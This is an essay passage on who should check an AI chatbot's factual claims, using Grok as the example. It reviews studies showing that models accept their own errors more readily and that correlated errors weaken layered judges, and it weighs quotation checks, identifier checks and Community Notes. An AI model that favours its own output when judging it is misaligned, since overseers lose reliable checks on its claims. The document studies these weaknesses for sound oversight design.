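In the earlier calculation, an invented judge blocked 85% of 300 unsupported claims and passed 630 of 700 supported ones, so 6.7% of the claims it accepted were unsupported. Suppose the judge has a reason to want these claims and blocks only 50% of the unsupported ones. Then 150 of the 780 claims it accepts (19.2%) are unsupported. If the judge had simply lowered its standard, it would also pass more of the supported claims, but even if it passed all 700, 150 of 850 accepted claims (17.6%) would be unsupported.

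A fall from 85% to 50% is much larger than the average effect of the profit goal. If the wish lowered the rate by seven points instead, to 78%, the judge would accept 66 unsupported claims, or 9.5% of all the claims it accepted. That share is still about two-fifths higher than before.

Real chatbots have an incentive to favour only some of the claims they consider, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims are welcome, that 30 of these are unsupported, and that the judge's rate of catching unsupported claims drops to 50% for those 30 only. In an audit of all accepted claims, about 8.1% would be unsupported, close to the original 6.7%. Among the accepted welcome claims, the share would be 19.2%.

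## What changes when someone or something else judges the evidence

In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, because he owned shares in the canal company he had ruled for. Lord Campbell, who sat on the appeal, said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham. But under English law nobody may judge their own case, so his financial interest disqualified him even if he had been fair.

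xAI made Grok the judge in its own case when it left Grok to decide whether its claims were well substantiated. A developer can move that decision to another model, to software that checks quotations, or to people. All of these cost time or money, so it is worth asking first whether models really go easy on their own claims.

### How strictly models check themselves

The cleanest experiments keep a claim the same and change only who appears to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with the same words, it stopped there without correcting the error.

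Tsui measured the gap as 1 − a/b, where a is how often the model reached the right answer after an error in its own reply, and b is how often it did so after the same error in the user's message. Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the gap averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovered from 80 errors in users' messages would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average gap by 89.3%, so the models were mostly able to correct the errors they had left uncorrected.

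Tsui had written these errors into the replies. When the errors were the models' own, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them after they were moved into a user's message. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models also rate identical code as more correct when it appears in their own turn, but that telling them who wrote the code makes little difference.

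In other tasks, a label does matter. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, to rate selections of 20 story ideas from 1 to 7. Every selection came from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so no model could recognise its own style. The models scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt labelled it as their own than when it labelled it as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. Without labels, they showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and dropped two judges that hardly varied their scores. The label may have had more influence here because the quality of a story idea can't be tested the way code can.

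In the experiment closest to judging evidence, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (*Verification Mirage*, 2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then gave each model wrong answers from all six to judge. The models judged in new conversations and weren't told which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

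A model may accept its own wrong answer without favouring it, because a model that mistook a shadow for a tumour when it answered will probably make the same mistake when it checks. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the models repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79.0% of the time.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested whether language models favour their own answers when they judge them against another answer. The study replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often chose that one too, and on average this accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Much of the apparent self-preference is therefore poor judgement on hard questions, though some self-preference remained.

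A judge may let an unsupported claim through because it favours the author or because it misreads the same scan twice. Hiding the author's identity can prevent favouritism but not the repeated misreading, so the developer also needs a judge that makes different mistakes.

### A second model that sees only the claim and the evidence

Under this arrangement, software sends each claim and the documents it is based on to another model in a new conversation, and publishes the claim only if that model finds it supported. The software leaves out the reasoning of the model that made the claim, because a checker that reads a bad argument may abandon a correct verdict, as one did in Howe and Carroll's experiments.

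The second model needs the documents. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had GPT-4o compare pairs of explanations without showing it the data they described. It picked the explanation presented first in 83% of comparisons. On average, it also preferred explanations whose author had seen only a summary of the data.

A separate judge has no earlier answer to repeat, which should help it catch a claim that goes further than its source. *PROVE* (2026) tested this on medical images and found that every model did worst when checking its own answers. GPT-5.4 reached an AUC of 0.821 as the judge, compared with 0.726 when models checked themselves. GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 even on its own answers, so part of that gain came from using a better judge.

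*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares ways of reviewing 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another company, found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models.

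The experiment's records are also poor. Song excluded one run of Claude's self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and could not verify the remaining Claude records. I would treat the experiment as a reason to try mixed pairs, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how much they help.

A separate judge can be worse at checking a claim than the model that made it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on difficult mathematics and found that Claude Sonnet 4 caught errors in its own solutions more easily than in those of two stronger models. A small, inexpensive model used to check a stronger one may therefore approve its mistakes.

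The second model also judges only the evidence it receives, so a speaker who passes on just the one lucky drug trial will still get its approval. A developer can let the second model run its own search, but that makes every check slower and more expensive.

### Quotations and evidence identifiers

A developer can instead require the model to quote the exact words from its source that support each claim. Ordinary software then searches the source for those words. This check involves no judgement, and a reader can repeat it.

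Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well models support clinical claims with quotations from medical guidelines. They had a model write 222 questions that four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes could answer. For each question, they gave fourteen models from six companies the same relevant sections and told them to follow every clinical claim with the section's identifier and a short quotation from it. They checked whether each claim had a quotation and whether the quotation was genuine, allowing for small differences in formatting. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged whether the genuine quotations supported every part of the claim.

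The table gives results for eight of the models, as shares of each model's claims.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Also counting support found elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
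| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The software check caught many faults in the weaker models. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, while all of Claude Opus 5's did. But quotations that passed often did not support the whole claim. Across all fourteen models, this happened for 3,147 (45%) of the 7,049 claims that had at least one genuine quotation. The rate ranged from 21% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Kimi K3.

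Nearly all of these quotations supported part of the claim, but 118 gave no support and two contradicted it. Usually, the model had added a detail that wasn't in the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks. Its quotation gave the dose and the purpose but no starting date. That date may well be right, but a doctor can't confirm it from the quotation alone. Less often, models turned a "should" into a "must", applied advice for one group to all patients, or presented an association as a cause.

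Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer claims are harder to support in full. Length explains only part of the difference between them, because Claude also did worse on claims of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations had to support every point, most improved, but a gap remained.

A model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, still gave the support verdicts. Two of the researchers independently labelled 70 cases, and DeepSeek's verdicts agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other. DeepSeek was also one of the fourteen models tested, though the researchers saw no sign that this made its ranking differ from the one other judges gave it. The questions were unusually favourable because the guidelines always contained the answer. On a politically contested subject, a model could easily find a genuine quotation from a bad source.

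Gupta's system, VERITYGATE, replaces quotations with identifiers. A conventional program works out which credit cards suit a household and produces numbered items of evidence. A language model then explains the recommendation and lists the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. Software checks four things:

- The cited item of evidence exists.
- The names are on an approved list.
- The numbers exactly match numbers in the data.
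- The evidence is of the type that the claim requires.

If a claim fails, the model receives the specific error and gets one chance to repair it. Users see only the claims that pass. Gupta ran 150 explanations per model, with these results:

| Model | Claims rejected at first | Claims rejected after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
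| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

Gupta warns that these rejection rates are not hallucination rates. The software rejects 2400.0 when the data contain 2400.00. It also rejects a correct comparison of two cards if the model cites the wrong type of item. After repair, all 841 of Claude's rejected claims broke the rule about types, and only one also had a number that failed the check. Claude's rejection rate fell slightly after repair, but this is not clearly an improvement, because Claude also produced fewer passing claims and so gave the user less information.

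VERITYGATE checks only what the model lists. In a small study with 25 claims, three people all rejected one claim that VERITYGATE had passed, because the sentence contained a phrase that the model hadn't listed. They all accepted four claims that VERITYGATE had rejected. A developer who adopts such a system needs to check the sentence itself as well as the list attached to it.

### People as judges on X

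People already judge claims on X. Volunteers write short corrections, called Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under a post only if people who have rated notes differently in the past agree it is helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to impose a verdict.

Users can also ask Grok. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Users asked for information in about 37% of the requests and asked whether something was true in 18%. Three-quarters of the users asked only once. Those who came back were more likely to want help in a debate (18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3%). Wack and Warren report that Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks leaned Republican, while those who asked its rival Perplexity leaned Democratic. If people choose the bot they expect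 to agree with them, they partly decide the verdict themselves.

Grok usually gives one, and quickly. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, its answers arrived after a median of 59 seconds.

Human verdicts were far rarer. Of the 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify, 15.6% received any Community Note and 3.3% displayed one. Displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. In the 2025 sample, volunteers wrote 8,018 notes on posts where users called on Grok, but raters found only 18.8% of them helpful enough to display.

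Community Notes volunteers may write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent it from appearing under the post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and raters marked these helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0%). A reader who doubts a true post can therefore get confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes.

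Bobek and colleagues found no sign that Grok's activity affects human correction. After they accounted for other differences, posts with more requests to Grok were no more likely to receive a helpful note. Grok's replies had a median of 44 views, so few volunteers would have seen any given reply.

Both studies look at notes on users' posts, and neither tests whether volunteers catch Grok's own mistakes. Volunteers seem unlikely to catch many, because Grok answers in replies and Community Notes rarely cover replies. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only one of 5,384 replies that users had questioned. If xAI wanted people to check whether claims meet an evidence condition, it would have to pay reviewers to read the claims before publication, and it couldn't then promise an answer within a minute.

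### Who judges the judge

A natural objection is that giving the decision to a second model seems only to move the problem. If we can't trust Grok to decide what "well substantiated" means, why should we trust the second model? The same question applies to a third judge, and at some point somebody has to apply a standard without supervision.

The usual reply is that judges can reduce error together even if each is fallible. The invented judge from earlier passes 45 of 300 unsupported claims and 630 of 700 supported ones. If a second judge has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it passes 15% of those 45, leaving about 7. Publishing only the claims both judges approve therefore lowers the unsupported share of published claims from 6.7% to 1.2%.

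Evidence that is easy to check also helps, even when the judge is the same fallible model. Jin and colleagues had each model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. A fresh copy of the model then described that detail without seeing either answer, and its description decided the verdict. In a first trial, this withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The copy had a narrower question to answer. A quotation narrows the question further, because anyone can look for the words in the source instead of trusting someone else's check.

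The calculation depends on the judges making independent errors, but models' errors are not independent. If the second judge passed every unsupported claim that the first passed, all 45 would remain. If it passed half, about 22 would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, so better judges may add less than their accuracy suggests.

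Using a second judge from another company may not solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Mixing leading commercial models with open ones gave the most independent information. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model for judging, but notes that the bias may remain because models learn from overlapping texts. For example, if a false claim about immigration appears on thousands of websites, most large models will have trained on it.

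Examining models' internal activity is not an easy way to avoid shared errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and trained probes on their internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, and were harder to detect.

The reply also fails when people disagree about the standard, as two judges could over Grok's claim about Hollywood. A third judge would break the tie, but xAI's instruction gives no basis for saying that the majority was right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a related problem, in which two very different kinds of AI judge made the same errors. Two possible causes were shared training and unwritten conventions that the human raters had followed. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal those conventions if none of the judges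 had seen them.

Community Notes displays no note when its volunteers disagree. Volunteers wrote notes on 20.2% of the questioned posts about politics and government, compared with an average of 15.6%, but only 2.7% of these posts displayed one, compared with an average of 3.3%. Withholding disputed notes is defensible for a public correction, but it makes the system less likely to give a verdict on the subjects for which xAI wrote its condition.

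### The cost of stricter checking

Adding a judge also blocks some supported claims. In the two-judge calculation, each judge wrongly rejects 10% of the supported claims, so adding the second judge reduces the number of supported claims published from 630 to 567. The developer loses 63 supported claims to stop about 38 unsupported ones, which is worthwhile for accusations of crime but not for restaurant opening hours.

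A developer that published only claims with fully supporting quotations would block 414 of Claude Opus 5's 658 clinical claims. For 316 of these, the judging model found the missing support elsewhere in the sections Claude had read. It is better to send such claims back for a longer quotation, which takes more time but keeps good advice.

Training a model to check itself has a similar drawback. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that such training cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 44.0% to 24.0% of questions, but also cut its right answers from 44.0% to 35.2%. The model lost nearly one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided.

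Removing claims can also mislead readers. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o mini's credit-card explanations contained no claim that VERITYGATE would pass. A user would notice an empty reply, but partial removal is harder to see. If the software passes a sentence about a card's rewards but drops the next one, about its annual fee, because of a formatting error, the remaining text is accurate but the advice is worse. A system that removes claims should therefore tell the reader and check whether the remaining text still gives a fair account.
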